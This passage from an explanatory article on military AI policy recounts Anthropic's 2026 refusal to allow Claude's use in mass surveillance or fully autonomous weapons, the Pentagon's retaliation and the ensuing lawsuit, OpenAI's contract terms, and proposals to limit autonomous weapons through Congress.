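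A ban on targeting people would be narrower and might stand a better chance of adoption, because states could still automate the defense of ships and attacks on tanks. But foot soldiers are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, so a state that expects to fight there would give up a great deal.

### Anthropic's refusal

A company that supplies AI to an army can also limit its use, whatever governments agree. Anthropic's Claude models were in use on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept much wider military use of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave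 Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Because he objected to the reliability of current AI and not to autonomous weapons in principle, Anthropic's limit, unlike a ban on delegation, could lapse as the models improve.

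The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons without human involvement, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. The second point is strong, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. The first does not explain why the department would not put its intentions into the contract.

On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

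OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The terms it published allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The terms cited the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI said would continue to apply even if the policy changed. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves.

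The cloud restriction is a real technical limit, since a drone that has lost its radio link can't consult a distant data center. The contract's wording provides much less protection, because the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each target.

Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, and the Pentagon still got advanced AI. The refusal may have had some indirect effect, since OpenAI published its limits while the dispute was making headlines and might have offered fewer otherwise. But a supplier's refusal constrains a buyer only if no rival has a comparable product, and several companies do.

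The June memorandum made such refusals riskier for every supplier. According to Small Wars Journal, it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy, and any waiver lasts at most a year. Contracts must also prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. The government's worry is legitimate, because soldiers can't depend on software that its maker might switch off during a war. But the same clause stops a company from enforcing its limits after a sale, so its only choice is whether to sell.

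Congress could put the limit on the buyer instead, so it would apply no matter which company supplied the model. In 2026 a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of the annual defense bill. The House version was less specific and mostly required the Pentagon to update its own directive.
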